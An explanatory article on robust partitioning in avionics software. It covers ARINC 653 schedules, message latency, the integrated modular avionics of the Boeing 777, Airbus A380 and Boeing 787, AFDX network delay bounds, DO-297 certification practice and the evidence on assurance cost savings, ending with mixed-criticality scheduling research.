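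The schedule leaves 12 ms of each frame unused, or 30% of the processor's time. If the maintenance program finishes after 2 ms, the other 6 ms of its window are also idle, because a fixed schedule does not reassign them. Researchers in mixed-criticality scheduling later tried to recover such time. The schedule also delays long jobs, so a self-test that needs 30 ms of processor time has to run over four frames and finishes 126 ms after it starts.

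A kernel could instead choose what to run from moment to moment. In rate-monotonic scheduling, the tasks that run most often have the highest priority. Under simplifying assumptions, every task meets its deadline if the processor is busy no more than 69% of the time. But this guarantee relies on correct estimates of how long each task takes. In the example, flight control runs most often, so it would have the highest priority, and if it got stuck, the displays would never run.

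The kernel could limit each partition to a quota of processor time. Rushby warned that a faulty program might use its quota in many tiny bursts, so that the overhead of switching would delay other programs more than its own running time does. He proposed subtracting the overhead of each switch from the quota of the task that caused it. He thought both quotas and fixed schedules could provide adequate partitioning, but fixed schedules are easier to check.

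### Ports and message delays

Partitions exchange messages through ports. A program sends a message to a named port, and the system's configuration determines which partitions receive it. ARINC 653 has two kinds of port. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits a regularly updated value such as airspeed. A queuing port stores messages in order until the receiver reads them, which suits commands that the receiver must not miss.

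Under a fixed schedule, a partition that sends a message to another should not wait for a reply. If it did, a faulty receiver could block it, and even a correct one could not reply until its own next window. Software fault isolation can make direct calls between partitions much faster, but that doesn't help if the schedule rules them out.

The order of the windows determines how long messages wait. Assume each program reads its inputs at the start of a window and sends its outputs at the end. A message flight control sends at 5 ms reaches the displays immediately, but one sent at 25 ms waits until 45 ms, in the next frame. A message from the displays to flight control waits 5 ms. The designer could eliminate that wait by moving the displays' window to 10–20 ms, but flight control's first message would then wait 5 ms.

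These delays add up when information passes through several partitions. Suppose the pilot presses a button, and the displays partition detects the press and reports it to flight control. If the press comes just before 5 ms, flight control responds by 25 ms, about 20 ms later. If it comes just after 5 ms, the displays partition does not detect it until 45 ms, and flight control responds at 65 ms, almost 60 ms later. Flight control has to remain safe with the longer delay, which the schedule makes predictable.

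The receiver also needs to know whether a delayed value is still good enough to use. Rushby recommends that the sender attach an expiry time, as Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time systems, proposed. If an engine's oil temperature changes by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, the sender can mark each reading as valid for 500 ms. For a value that changes quickly, such as altitude, the sender can also supply its rate of change so that the receiver can estimate the current value.

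### Configuration tables and health monitoring

Before flight, a system integrator prepares configuration tables that define the schedule, the memory layout and the connections between ports. These tables need as much care as the kernel, because even a kernel that works perfectly will enforce an incorrect table. Krodel raises a similar concern about the linker, the tool that combines the programs into one system and can determine which software goes into which partition. For highly critical applications, engineers have to check the linker's output carefully.

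Fixed tables can make later changes cheaper. According to Krodel, a partitioned system may cost less to recertify after a change that stays inside one partition, does not affect other partitions' memory, and leaves process timing and the major frame's schedule unchanged. In the example, the maintenance team could rewrite its program freely within its 8 ms. If the program needed 9 ms, the integrator would have to change the schedule and reconsider how that affects the rest of the system, even though the extra time is available.

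The tables also specify how the system responds to errors at the level of a process, a partition or the whole computer. ARINC 653 calls this health monitoring. If the stuck maintenance program missed a deadline, for example, the system might restart that process, restart its partition or just record the error. Restarting may not be enough if another partition was relying on the program's answer, so programs also need a safe way to continue when a service fails.

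### Interference that outlasts a window

Work that a program starts can continue after the program's window ends. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, gives the example of a direct memory transfer that runs into the next partition's window, where it competes for memory and slows the next program down. In the schedule above, a transfer that the maintenance program starts at 32 ms has until 40 ms to finish before it can affect flight control. The displays' window begins at 5 ms, as soon as flight control's window ends, so any overrun from flight control takes time from the displays. Rushby suggested that the kernel could block access to the devices for the last few milliseconds of each window.

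Interrupts can also take time from the wrong partition. Suppose a faulty network device sends 100 interrupts during one of flight control's windows, and the kernel needs 10 microseconds to record each. Flight control loses 1 ms of its 5 ms window to messages meant for another partition. The integrator could allow extra time for a fixed number of interrupts, but flight control would then depend on the device not exceeding that number. Rushby's stricter solution is to hold interrupts back until the partition they are meant for runs, or to have that partition check its devices regularly.

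The processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, can also let one program slow another. While the maintenance program runs, its data may replace flight control's data in the cache. Flight control then runs more slowly at the start of its next window, because it has to fetch its data from main memory again. The kernel can empty the cache at every switch so that programs always start under the same conditions, but this takes time.

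This effect also makes it less reliable to test a program with the other partitions empty, because an empty partition leaves the cache almost undisturbed and flight control may run faster in the test than on the aircraft. The computer does not meet Rushby's alternative standard, which includes performance, and flight control is not strictly protected. Flight control can still be safely protected if its time window is long enough for the slowest case.

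Finding a program's worst-case running time is difficult on a modern processor. Rushby notes that in some designs the worst-case time is commonly twice the average. Krodel adds that a detailed model of such a processor is hard to build and verify, while a simple one may give estimates so long that a fast processor is of little use.

### Why conformance is not enough

An operating system can provide every ARINC 653 service correctly and still let one partition slow another through the cache or a memory transfer. Interface tests check only that calls do what the standard specifies, not what else the calls, the processor and the devices might do. Showing that there are no unintended effects is harder, and engineers must do it for a particular combination of processor, kernel, board support package and configuration.

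In 2020, Rapita Systems quoted this warning from Supplement 5 to Part 1 of ARINC 653: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning." Part 1 covers the required services. Part 0 is an overview, Part 2 adds extended services, Part 3 specifies conformity tests, Part 4 defines a smaller set of services, and Part 5 recommends capabilities for the underlying software.

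RTCA later addressed robust partitioning in separate guidance, DO-297. Its definition requires that a function have no *unintended* effect on the others, a qualification that Rushby's alternative standard lacked. Rapita considers partitioning on a single processor core "largely a solved problem", although it has a commercial interest in saying so. It is not as confident about processors with several cores, where programs in different partitions can use the same memory at the same time.

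## From separate boxes to shared computers on the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787, 1995 to 2011

When ARINC 653 appeared in 1997, most airliners still had a federated architecture, with a separate computer for each function. Bieber, Boniol and colleagues (2012), in *New Challenges for Future Avionic Architectures*, give the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 as examples. In the A340's flight control system, each function had its own computers, sensors and actuators. The certification guidance of the time suited this design. Krodel and Romanski (2008), in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, note that DO-178B assumed separate units connected by dedicated wiring, and covered only software integration within one unit.

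The drawback of separate boxes was that a new function usually required another one. The trade magazine article *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2006) puts the number of individual systems at up to 50. Airlines wanted better flight management, maintenance and entertainment systems, but aircraft were running out of room for the boxes. Airlines also had to stock spares for many different computers around the world.

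The Airbus manager Butz wrote in 2007, in *The Airbus Approach to Open Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, that putting several functions in one box saved weight and volume but not money. Faults spread from one function to another, the boxes became less reliable, and it was unclear which company was liable. Shared computers needed software to keep the functions apart. This software was expensive to develop, so manufacturers had to spread its cost by using the same computers for many functions and several aircraft.

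This combination of shared computers, a shared network and partitioning is called integrated modular avionics (IMA).

### The Boeing 777's shared cabinets

The Boeing 777, introduced in 1995, was the first airliner with integrated modular avionics (IMA). Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) describes its Airplane Information Management System (AIMS), which Honeywell built. Two cabinets of plug-in modules did the processing for ten functions, including flight management, the main cockpit displays and maintenance. Honeywell's operating system separated programs in memory and time, and the operating system's design became the basis for ARINC 653. The central maintenance program (Level D), cockpit communications (Level C) and a gateway that passed data between the aircraft's buses (Level A) could share a processor, even though Honeywell developed and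 verified each one independently.

Partitioning software cannot contain a fault if the processor running it computes incorrectly. Each AIMS processing module therefore had two identical processors that executed the same instructions, while the hardware compared all their inputs and outputs. If the two differed, the module withheld its results until it had checked that it was working properly. A second copy of a program could be running elsewhere, ready to take over. This design protects against a processor failure, but a design error shared by both processors could make them produce the same wrong result, which the comparison would not detect.

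AIMS seems to have been reliable in service. Butz writes in his abstract that it proved "at least" ten times as reliable as conventional controllers, but in the body of his paper he writes "up to" ten times. He gives no data to show which is right. He was an Airbus manager, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the reliability of a system on a Boeing aircraft.

### Common modules on the A380

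Airbus wanted to use shared computers more widely than in AIMS, which handled mainly cockpit functions and used Honeywell's proprietary cabinets. It therefore chose standard modules that other suppliers could also build, and used them for functions throughout the aircraft. The main module, the core processing input/output module (CPIOM), was a self-contained computer with its own connections to sensors and equipment.

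According to Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007), the A380 had 30 such boxes, counting some that handled only input and output. They came in eight types, which used the same memory and power supply cards but different input/output cards. The CPIOMs hosted 22 software functions from about 11 suppliers. These included air conditioning, fuel management, landing gear and the routing of messages between the aircraft and its airline. Some systems, such as Honeywell's flight management software, still had their own computers.

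Under the old arrangement, a supplier delivered a complete system, including the computer. On the A380, the supplier delivered the mechanical equipment and a program, and Airbus provided the computer. Butz describes how the program reached the aircraft:

1. Airbus collected each supplier's needs for memory, processor time and signals, and the module manufacturer designed the CPIOMs to meet them.
2. Airbus gave suppliers a detailed user guide and software that imitated a CPIOM, so they could start testing before the hardware existed.
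3. Each supplier then tested its program on a real CPIOM that Airbus had configured as it would be on the aircraft, but without the other suppliers' programs.
4. Airbus combined the finished programs with the configuration tables.
5. Workers on the final assembly line loaded the result into empty CPIOMs on the aircraft.

The third step relies on partitioning, because without it, adding the other programs could invalidate the test. The module manufacturer had to demonstrate that partitions could not interfere with each other, and Airbus repeated the check with its own tests. Butz says suppliers got their functions working on the modules 6 to 12 months earlier than on conventional computers. He credits early planning and the software emulators, so the time saved does not measure the effect of partitioning alone.

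Sharing also requires spare capacity. Butz writes in *Motor Mikroelektronik* (2008, in German) that Airbus added a reserve of about 50% to the total resources suppliers requested, and that up to seven functions typically shared a module. Airbus expected that some failures would be hard to attribute with so many companies involved, so it set up a board of experts to arbitrate. The board had not had to meet over a case by March 2007, but the A380 had not yet carried paying passengers.

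### The 787's Common Core System

Boeing returned to central cabinets for the 787, which entered service in 2011. Aviation Today's *Boeing 787 Integration's Next Step* (2005) describes the Common Core System, supplied by Smiths Aerospace, later part of GE Aviation. Its two cabinets contained general processing modules, power modules, network switches and some specialised modules from other companies. Boeing planned to run up to 80 functions on the system, including flight management, maintenance and cockpit display software.

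Smiths used a commercial operating system from Wind River that complied with ARINC 653. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief systems engineer for the 787, said that with a standard interface "we're not held hostage by the maker of that central core system" when Boeing adds a function years later.

The 787 also separated computing from wiring more thoroughly than the A380. Remote data concentrators, small units spread around the aircraft, put signals from nearby sensors on the network and sent signals to the equipment that the programs controlled. A program could therefore read a distant sensor without a dedicated wire from that sensor to the cabinet. The concentrators could also connect an older radio that had only a traditional data bus.

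| | Boeing 777 | Airbus A380 | Boeing 787 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computers | Two cabinets | 30 separate boxes of eight types | Two cabinets |
| Main platform supplier | Honeywell | Thales and Airbus | Smiths Aerospace |
| Link between shared processors | A bus inside each cabinet, with another between them | Switched Ethernet | Switched fibre-optic Ethernet |
| Functions hosted | 10 | 22 | Up to 80 |

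The function counts are a poor measure of how much each aircraft integrated, because a manufacturer can describe the same software as one function or several. A clearer difference is that the A380's input/output cards tied modules to particular systems. Butz proposed moving the analogue connections from future Airbus modules to remote data concentrators, so that a module's location would matter less. Airbus was considering an arrangement much like Boeing's.

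### Partitioning the network

Programs must be kept apart inside a computer and also prevented from blocking each other's messages. Bieber and colleagues give the example of a network that carries both navigation data and maintenance reports. A minor piece of equipment fails and triggers a flood of alarms and reports, which delays the navigation data on its way to flight control and makes a trivial failure potentially catastrophic. Ordinary Ethernet does not prevent this, because messages that need the same exit from a switch have to queue.

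The A380's network, Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX), prevents any one function from flooding it with messages. AFDX follows the ARINC 664 standard, which also covers the 787's network. It divides traffic into virtual links, each dedicated to one function. Each link has a bandwidth allocation gap, the minimum time between two successive messages. A traffic shaper enforces the gap by delaying messages that come too soon.

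Suppose link *i* sends messages of at most *Lᵢ* bits, at least *Tᵢ* seconds apart. In any period of *t* seconds it can send at most:

*Lᵢ* + *Lᵢt*/*Tᵢ*

The first term allows for a message at the very start of the period, and the second for one more after each gap. Now suppose *n* links share an exit that transmits *R* bits per second, and that their combined average rate is no more than *R*. If the switch adds a fixed processing time *D* and sends messages in order of arrival, then:

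delay ≤ *D* + (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *Lₙ*)/*R*

The worst case occurs when every link sends its largest message at the same moment. Suppose 20 links share an exit with a speed of 100 megabits per second, the speed used on the A380, and each sends up to 1,000 bytes every 8 ms. A message takes 0.08 ms to transmit, so if all 20 arrive together, the last one finishes after 1.6 ms plus *D*. The switch needs room for 20 messages, and the queue empties long before the next ones are due. If the maintenance program produces 1,000 reports at once, its link still releases only one every 8 ms. The reports pile up or get lost, but the navigation data still arrives within 1.6 ms plus *D*.

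The calculation becomes harder when messages pass through several switches. If the first switch delays one message by 1.5 ms but doesn't delay the following message, they reach the second switch 6.5 ms apart instead of 8 ms. Engineers have to account for this bunching at every later switch, and they do so with network calculus, a mathematical technique that represents traffic and switches as curves. Bieber and colleagues report that network calculus formed part of the case for certifying the A380's network. Engineers used it to prove that no queue would overflow and that every message would arrive within a calculated time.

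This guarantee is weaker than that of a dedicated wire. The actual delay varies from message to message, and the calculated limit may be well above the longest delay that occurs. The proof also holds only if every link keeps to its gap. For the property "navigation data arrives on time", the trusted computing base therefore includes the traffic shapers, the switches and the network's configuration tables.

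The tables make the network physically easy to change. Butz notes that adding a connection used to mean installing a wire, whereas AFDX needs only a new entry for the virtual link. But the new link takes capacity from the others. In the example, a 21st link would raise the worst-case delay for the others by 0.08 ms, so engineers have to check that every affected function can tolerate the increase.

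### Functions that kept their own computers

On the 787, primary flight control stayed outside the Common Core System. Honeywell supplied separate cabinets containing the flight control computers and the electronics that drive the actuators, which move the control surfaces. The cabinets had their own power supply because of "the very high criticality of the flight control system", a Honeywell manager told Aviation Today in 2005. The system used different types of processor so that a design fault in one type would not disable them all.

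Butz sets out Airbus's explicit rule in his German paper. The loss of a single module or network switch could have at most a major effect, and should occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The loss of the whole IMA system could be hazardous, but should occur no more than once in 10 million hours. A function whose failure would be catastrophic must fail less than once in a billion hours, so it could not depend on the IMA system alone. It needed its own protection, such as a dissimilar computer or a separate, dissimilar data connection.

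If the IMA system fails at most once in 10 million hours and the target is once in a billion hours, the backup may fail at most 1% of the times it is needed. This calculation holds only if the two fail independently. Another CPIOM with the same processor and operating system would not meet this condition, because one design error could stop both.

Airbus imposed the rule because many functions could be lost together, not because it expected a failure of the modules' partitioning, which had to meet Level A. Partitioning cannot keep a program running when its computer fails. Even a single failed module could disable seven functions, whereas a failed box in a federated aircraft would usually disable one. Designers therefore have to consider which functions the aircraft can do without at the same time before they assign them to a module.

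In 2007, an Airbus director told Aviation Today that the A380's IMA functions included "electrical flight control". Under Butz's rule, however, a function of catastrophic criticality could not have depended on the shared modules alone.

Butz describes the limit as ordinary caution about a new technology. Airbus was similarly cautious with electronic flight control in the 1980s, when it kept mechanical backups for some of the controls. Butz says the A340-600 of 1999 was the first aircraft with entirely electronic flight controls. Airbus might similarly trust IMA with more functions as it gains experience, although years of good service are weak evidence against a shared design error that appears only in rare conditions.

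### What sharing saved in hardware

Boeing's best-known figure is a saving of 2,000 pounds (907 kg) in avionics weight compared with earlier aircraft. It promised the saving in 2005, and in February 2007, before the aircraft had flown, Aviation Today reported that Boeing said it had achieved it. Neither article identifies the earlier aircraft or states how much of the saving came from shared computers. Sinnett also said that the Common Core System had eliminated more than 100 separate units.

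Some of the 2,000 pounds may have had little to do with IMA. Rockwell Collins, which supplied the 787's radios, said its new model was 25% lighter than existing ones. On the 777, better electronics made the upgraded cabinets 32 pounds lighter than the originals and cut their heat output by 39%, although both versions were IMA.

Airbus's claim changed as others repeated it. In Aviation Today, Airbus said that IMA had halved the part numbers of the A380's processor units, meaning the number of different types. The European Space Agency's page *Airbus A380* (2014) and Bieber and colleagues say that IMA halved the number of units. Both claims may be true, but they are different. Halving the types reduces the range of spares an airline has to stock, but it need not reduce the number of computers on the aircraft.

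There is even less evidence on volume and wiring. Honeywell claimed that its surveillance system for the A380 took up 50% less space and weighed 40% less than separate equipment, but the system combined several functions in Honeywell's own unit and did not run on the CPIOMs. Boeing included wiring in its promised weight saving but gave no separate figure for it. The manufacturers' figures are all unaudited. Watkins and Walter (2007), in *Transitioning from federated avionics architectures to Integrated Modular Avionics*, argue that IMA saves weight and power by using computing resources more efficiently, which is plausible, but they worked for GE Aviation, which supplied the 787's system.

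Savings in hardware are also separate from savings in assurance. In the earlier cost model, assuring a federated aircraft's functions already costs only *apN* + *b*(1 − *p*)*N*, because a program on its own computer only has to meet its own level. IMA adds *aK* for the kernel, plus the cost of assuring the network, though it also replaces operating software that the separate boxes would have needed. Compared with a federated aircraft, the main benefit of partitioning was therefore to let manufacturers run programs on shared hardware without raising every program to Level A.

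### Later aircraft and the next generation

According to George's *Airbus A350's Enhanced, Modular Avionics*, the A350 hosts more functions on CPIOMs than the A380, which eliminates several more stand-alone units. IMA also spread to smaller aircraft, including the ATR 600, a regional turboprop, according to Thales' *Taking integration and connectivity to the next level*. The same article describes research with Airbus and about 30 other partners on a successor called Extended Modular Avionics. The platform Thales now markets for next-generation aircraft, described in *FlexFlyt Integrated Modular Avionics*, still combines modular computers with robust partitioning.

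The A380 and 787 rely on fixed tables, so if a module fails, its functions stay lost unless another copy is already running elsewhere. Bieber and colleagues worked with Thales and Airbus on a design that would move the functions to a working module instead. The aircraft could then keep to its schedule for longer before needing repairs. But each move would change which programs share a computer and which messages share a switch, so engineers would have to establish that the partitions and delay limits hold in every arrangement these moves could produce.

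## Accepting components one at a time, and what partitioning saves, 1999 to 2026

Partitioning saves assurance work only if the authorities accept evidence about one program without re-examining its neighbours. The FAA traditionally made this difficult by approving software only as part of a particular product. According to the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), a supplier that wanted to reuse a program could either resubmit all the evidence and repeat the work, or trace the evidence back through the earlier approval and justify it for the new system.

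In November 2005, RTCA published a more systematic approach in DO-297, its guidance on integrated modular avionics, which lets a developer obtain acceptance for separate parts of a system. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) explains that acceptance is the authority's acknowledgement, typically a letter or stamped data sheet, that a part meets its defined requirements. Acceptance does not permit installation on an aircraft, but it counts as credit towards a later certification. With incremental acceptance, an integrator can add a program to a shared computer without the authority having to accept the existing programs again.

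A draft revision of that guidance, the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, sets much the same benchmark for the shared computer as Rushby's Gold Standard.

### The six tasks of DO-297

DO-297 divides the work into six tasks. The last column shows who typically leads each one, but the companies on a project can assign the tasks differently.

| Task | Main work | Typical leader |
|---|---|---|
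| 1. Module | Develop the shared computer, including its partitioning, and document it for users | Platform supplier |
| 2. Application | State what resources a program needs, and verify that it respects the platform's limits | Application supplier |
| 3. System | Verify that all the programs together respect those limits, and that each gets the resources it needs | Integrator |
| 4. Aircraft | Install the system and test it with the rest of the aircraft | Certification applicant |
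| 5. Change | Find out which evidence a modification invalidates, and replace it | Whoever makes the change, with the integrator |
| 6. Reuse | Show that an accepted part's assumptions hold in a new project | The new project's integrator |

The first three tasks can use isolation to reduce repeated testing. As Krodel and Romanski describe the process, the platform supplier first tests the operating system and its partitioning on the real hardware. Each application supplier then tests its program alone on that platform, with the minimum memory, processor time and input/output agreed with the integrator. Finally, the integrator loads all the programs and confirms that each has the same settings as in its own test. If partitioning is robust, running the programs together should not change how any of them behaves, so the integrator may not have to repeat some of the earlier tests.

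In an Airbus module with seven functions, the seven programs form 21 pairs, and without partitions either program in a pair might disturb the other. Partitions let engineers verify each program separately and then check how the programs use shared resources.

The integrator must still test the traffic on shared data buses, the use of interrupts and the messages between programs. The certification authority must also agree in advance to any credit for earlier tests. Krodel and Romanski warn that if integration reveals a scheduling fault in an already accepted operating system, the system may lose all its acceptance credit. The application suppliers' tests also relied on that operating system.

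### What a change reopens

Suppose an airline wants the Level D maintenance program in the earlier schedule to keep a longer fault history. The new version still fits its memory and its 8 ms window, and it sends the same messages as before. The table compares the work this change requires with and without partitions.

| Evidence | With partitions | Without partitions |
|---|---|---|
| The changed program | Verify the change to Level D, mainly against the high-level requirements | Verify the change to Level A, including the design, the code and every condition in each decision |
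| Flight control and displays | Existing evidence stays valid | Show that the change cannot corrupt their data or delay them, and repeat tests where necessary |
| Memory and timing | Confirm that the new version fits its existing allocation | Analyse the new memory layout and timing of all the software |
| The whole computer | Check that the new version loads and communicates correctly | Repeat integration tests on the combined software |

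Partitioning saves work here because the changed code needs less evidence and the existing evidence for the unchanged programs remains valid. Reusing that existing evidence can be the larger saving when a small change affects a computer that runs a lot of critical software.

Both savings shrink if the change crosses a partition boundary. If pilots need to see the fault history, the integrator must add a port and a message to the configuration tables. The display supplier must also change its program and verify that bad data from the maintenance program cannot cause a dangerous display.

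### The Dutch helicopter

In the helicopter project that Keuning described in 1999, engineers reported both their reasoning and their measurements, which is rare. Part of the display-management unit's software was Level A because the unit handled some flight data whose corruption could be catastrophic.

The team's Intel 386EX processor offered two methods of memory protection. Segmentation, which divides memory into blocks of varying size, proved too slow, so the team used paging, which divides memory into blocks of a fixed size, here 4 kilobytes. The fixed size could have made it hard to protect small special-purpose memories, but the team analysed how the application used them and found no serious problem.

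In the certified system, partitioning used only about 1% of the processor's capacity. It added about 20 kilobytes each to the 496 kilobytes of permanent memory and the 512 kilobytes of working memory. Keuning gives the increase as approximately 5%, although his figures work out at about 4%.

These partitions separated assurance levels, whereas ARINC 653 partitions usually separate functions. A single task could use code from several levels, and the kernel changed the task's access rights whenever it moved between them. Code could write only to data at its own level. It could read data from any level, but the team had to verify that invalid data from a lower level could not make critical code fail in an uncontrolled way. Only Level A code could call code at another level, so Level B code could not start Level E code, which was not allowed to run in flight.

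Keuning describes no fixed time windows like those of ARINC 653. The low overhead is therefore good evidence that memory protection can be efficient, but we can infer little from it about the overhead of time partitioning.

The team expected partitioning to save effort mainly when the software was changed later. Since partitioning took only about 1% of the total development effort, it may have saved effort sooner. If it required no other work, it would have increased the initial effort only if raising the Level B and E software to Level A would have added less than 1%. This is possible, because those components were relatively small, but the team may also have expected partitioning to take more effort than it did.

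Keuning says the reduction in verification "easily" compensated for the effort of partitioning, especially for modifications. The project measured that effort, but he does not report how many hours any modification took, so the saving is unmeasured.

### Reusing an accepted component

The other potential saving comes from using the same kernel on several aircraft. The FAA's 2004 guidance, Advisory Circular 20-148, sets out how a developer can carry evidence from one project to the next:

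1. For each DO-178B objective, the developer states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what the integrator still has to do.
2. The component goes through certification as part of a real product.
3. The FAA then issues an acceptance letter that describes the component's limitations.
4. A later project can use the unchanged component within those limitations, and the FAA does not review the component's data again unless it identifies a new concern.

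According to the FAA, a component's developer typically cannot complete some of the work, including timing and memory analysis, integration testing and validating the integrity of partitioning, so this is left to the later project. An accepted kernel comes with much of its evidence, but the integrator still has to establish that it separates programs on the new computer.

Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) shows why companies wanted a new process and why they hesitated to use it. A manager at Rockwell Collins said that getting approval to reuse software through a different FAA office could take more than 50% of the original certification effort. In the earlier cost model, four projects sharing a kernel had a share of 5,000 units each. If each reuse cost half as much as the first use, each share would rise to 12,500. This adjustment is pessimistic because the Rockwell Collins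 figure does not include the effort of writing the software.

BAE Systems considered the new process for components of the flight controls on the S-92 helicopter, including the operating system, but concluded that it would cost more than the traditional approach for that application. Its director of software engineering said he would not mind going first if he had "four or five" very similar applications. Honeywell's certification manager pointed out that the first company to use a component does extra work that may help a competitor.

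An early acceptance letter covered a Level C program that compressed speech in an aircraft radio. The program was tied to particular hardware, so moving it to other hardware would require some requalification. Green Hills Software had used the traditional approach 15 times to deliver certification packages for versions of its operating system, so reuse did not depend on acceptance letters.

### The new costs

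Someone first has to pay for a Level A operating system. An executive at LynuxWorks, an operating-system supplier, told Aviation Today that one person could scrutinise about 20 lines of code a day, and that a kernel might contain 100,000 to 200,000 lines. At that rate, the scrutiny alone would take one person 5,000 to 10,000 working days. Such a kernel makes sense only if the supplier can sell it to many projects.

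A modern supplier sells much of the evidence with the software. Lukić, Durak and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Reconfiguration in Integrated Modular Avionics*, describe the kit of evidence sold with PikeOS, an operating system that has met Level A. One of them works for SYSGO, which makes PikeOS. The kit contains requirements, test reports and analyses, including worst-case execution times. But the time PikeOS takes to switch partitions depends partly on the configuration and on what the previous partition must finish first, so a customer cannot use one switching time from the kit in every schedule.

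Preparing the configuration tables also takes work. *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics*, published in 2025 by Lukić, Friedrich and Durak of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a method for generating them automatically. Engineers draw a model of the computer and its partitions, and a script uses it to write the configuration file. Each partition's time allocation consists of a duration, a period and an offset from the start of the schedule.

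Even two partitions can be difficult to fit together. Suppose one needs 30 ms every 100 ms and the other needs 30 ms every 150 ms. Together they need only half the processor's time, but no choice of offsets keeps them apart. The gap between their starting times shifts in steps of 50 ms, the greatest common divisor of the two periods, and 50 ms is too short to hold both windows. For two strictly periodic partitions, the durations must satisfy:

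*d*₁ + *d*₂ ≤ gcd(*p*₁, *p*₂)

where *d* is a partition's duration and *p* its period.

The DLR researchers discuss three checks on a configuration: that partitions' time windows do not overlap, that each area of memory belongs to only one partition, and that the system can recover from faults at every level. They tried the method on five placeholder programs, including ones for flight control and flight management. The programs ran 200, 100, 66, 50 and 33 times in 10 simulated seconds, consistent with periods of 50 to 300 ms.

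This shows that the method can produce a consistent schedule, which could prevent many clerical errors. Whether real programs would finish within their windows remains untested, because the test programs did no real work and the simulation did not reproduce the timing of aircraft hardware. Lukić and colleagues say the method can reduce development and verification time, but they do not measure the reduction.

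Coordination adds further work. Krodel and Romanski note that each supplier may have its own fault-tracking system, so the companies have to agree on how to share reports. A supplier may have to help investigate a fault that turns out to be in another company's product, and may need a maintenance contract covering such work for as long as the aircraft flies. Gasiorowski adds in *Efficient Certification of Highly Integrated and Complex Aircraft Systems* (2012) that responsibilities shared between aircraft makers and suppliers complicate contracts, and reports that the FAA and EASA differed on how to apply the relevant standards.

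### How strong the evidence for a saving is

The case that partitioning brings savings rests mostly on reasoning, company statements and individual projects. Keuning measured the overhead of one system. Collins described the cost of repeating approvals, while BAE found that the new reuse process would have cost more on one project. In *Certify and Fly Right*, a presentation by an avionics supplier, Custer lists lower cost, reuse and easier maintenance among the advantages of integrated modular avionics, but gives no figures. None of these sources compares the total assurance effort for similar systems with and without partitions.

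The table of re-verification work makes a saving on later changes very plausible, especially when they are frequent and stay inside low-level partitions. The evidence does not establish how large the saving is, or how often it covers the cost of the operating system and integration.

A fair comparison would need systems with the same functions and assurance levels. It would count hours at every company involved, because work the integrator saves may only have moved to a supplier. It would include buying or developing the kernel, preparing the configuration and obtaining approval. Keuning's team expected most of its benefit after the first certification, so the comparison would also need to cover several years of changes, including those that cross partition boundaries.

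The comparison would also need two baselines. An unpartitioned shared computer, where every program has to meet the highest level, would show how much assurance work partitioning avoids. A federated system, where each program already has its own level, would show whether sharing hardware saves enough to justify the extra assurance work it creates.

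## Mixed-criticality scheduling theory and its gap with certification practice, 2007 to 2026

The fixed schedules of ARINC 653 leave the processor idle whenever a program finishes before its window ends. Critical programs can leave a lot of idle time, because integrators size the windows for a cautious estimate of the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long the code can run. A manufacturer may therefore have to add computers to an aircraft even though the existing ones have unused processor time.

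Vestal, who worked at Honeywell, gave figures for this reserve from three avionics systems in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007). For each task, a piece of software that the processor runs repeatedly, he compared the longest execution time observed in tests with the time limit the system enforced. The table shows how much of the processor the tasks would use at their longest observed times and at their limits.

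| System | Longest observed runs | Enforced limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 93.1% |

The third system set aside about a third of its processor time in case tasks ran longer than they had in testing. These systems could still use some of that time because they ran tasks by priority instead of in fixed windows, so when one task finished early, another could run in the time left. Vestal writes that engineers often relied on this spare time when they judged whether less critical tasks would meet their deadlines. He wanted a systematic way to account for it.

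### One task, several worst-case times

Vestal conjectured that the more confidence engineers need in a worst-case execution time (WCET) bound, the larger the bound. For an ordinary task, they might use the longest execution time from normal tests. For a more critical task, they would write tests to provoke the slowest path through the code, and for the most critical, they might analyse the paths and count processor cycles. The same code then has several WCET estimates, one for each assurance level.

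Vestal proposed checking each task's deadline with execution-time estimates made for that task's own assurance level. A Level A task has to meet its deadline even if every task that can delay it runs for its Level A time. A Level D task only has to meet its deadline when the tasks that can delay it run for their Level D times.

Burns and Davis (2018), in *A Survey of Research into Mixed Criticality Systems*, give an example of how mixed-criticality scheduling can reduce the number of processor cores a system needs. Under a conservative analysis, a safety-critical component needs two cores and a less critical component needs one, for a total of three. A less conservative analysis finds that the critical component needs only one core, so two cores are enough for normal operation. If the critical component ever needs both, the system abandons the other component.

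The kernel gives a Level D program a Level A time bound by cutting the program off at its limit. This works even though nobody has shown to Level A standards that the program is free of endless loops.

Vestal's data neither confirm nor refute his conjecture, which concerns the same code analysed in different ways. In the system he describes task by task, the enforced limits were 15% to 19% above the longest observed runs for Level A tasks, 53% above for the only Level C task, and 0% to 48% above for Level D tasks, but these figures come from different tasks. Nobody had collected several estimates for each task, so Vestal had to construct them from the observed times and the enforced limits.

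*Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (Graydon and Bate, 2013) examined the conjecture more closely. It almost certainly holds between testing and sound analysis of every path, because a test records only times that occurred and so never overestimates the worst case, while the analysis never underestimates it. One analysis came within 20% of the longest observed run, but on processors with several levels of cache the overestimate can be 100% or more. The conjecture may fail between two analysis tools, because the tool with better evidence of correctness may give the lower figure. Graydon and Bate did not think this mattered much, since engineers could use the lower, more trustworthy figure at every level.

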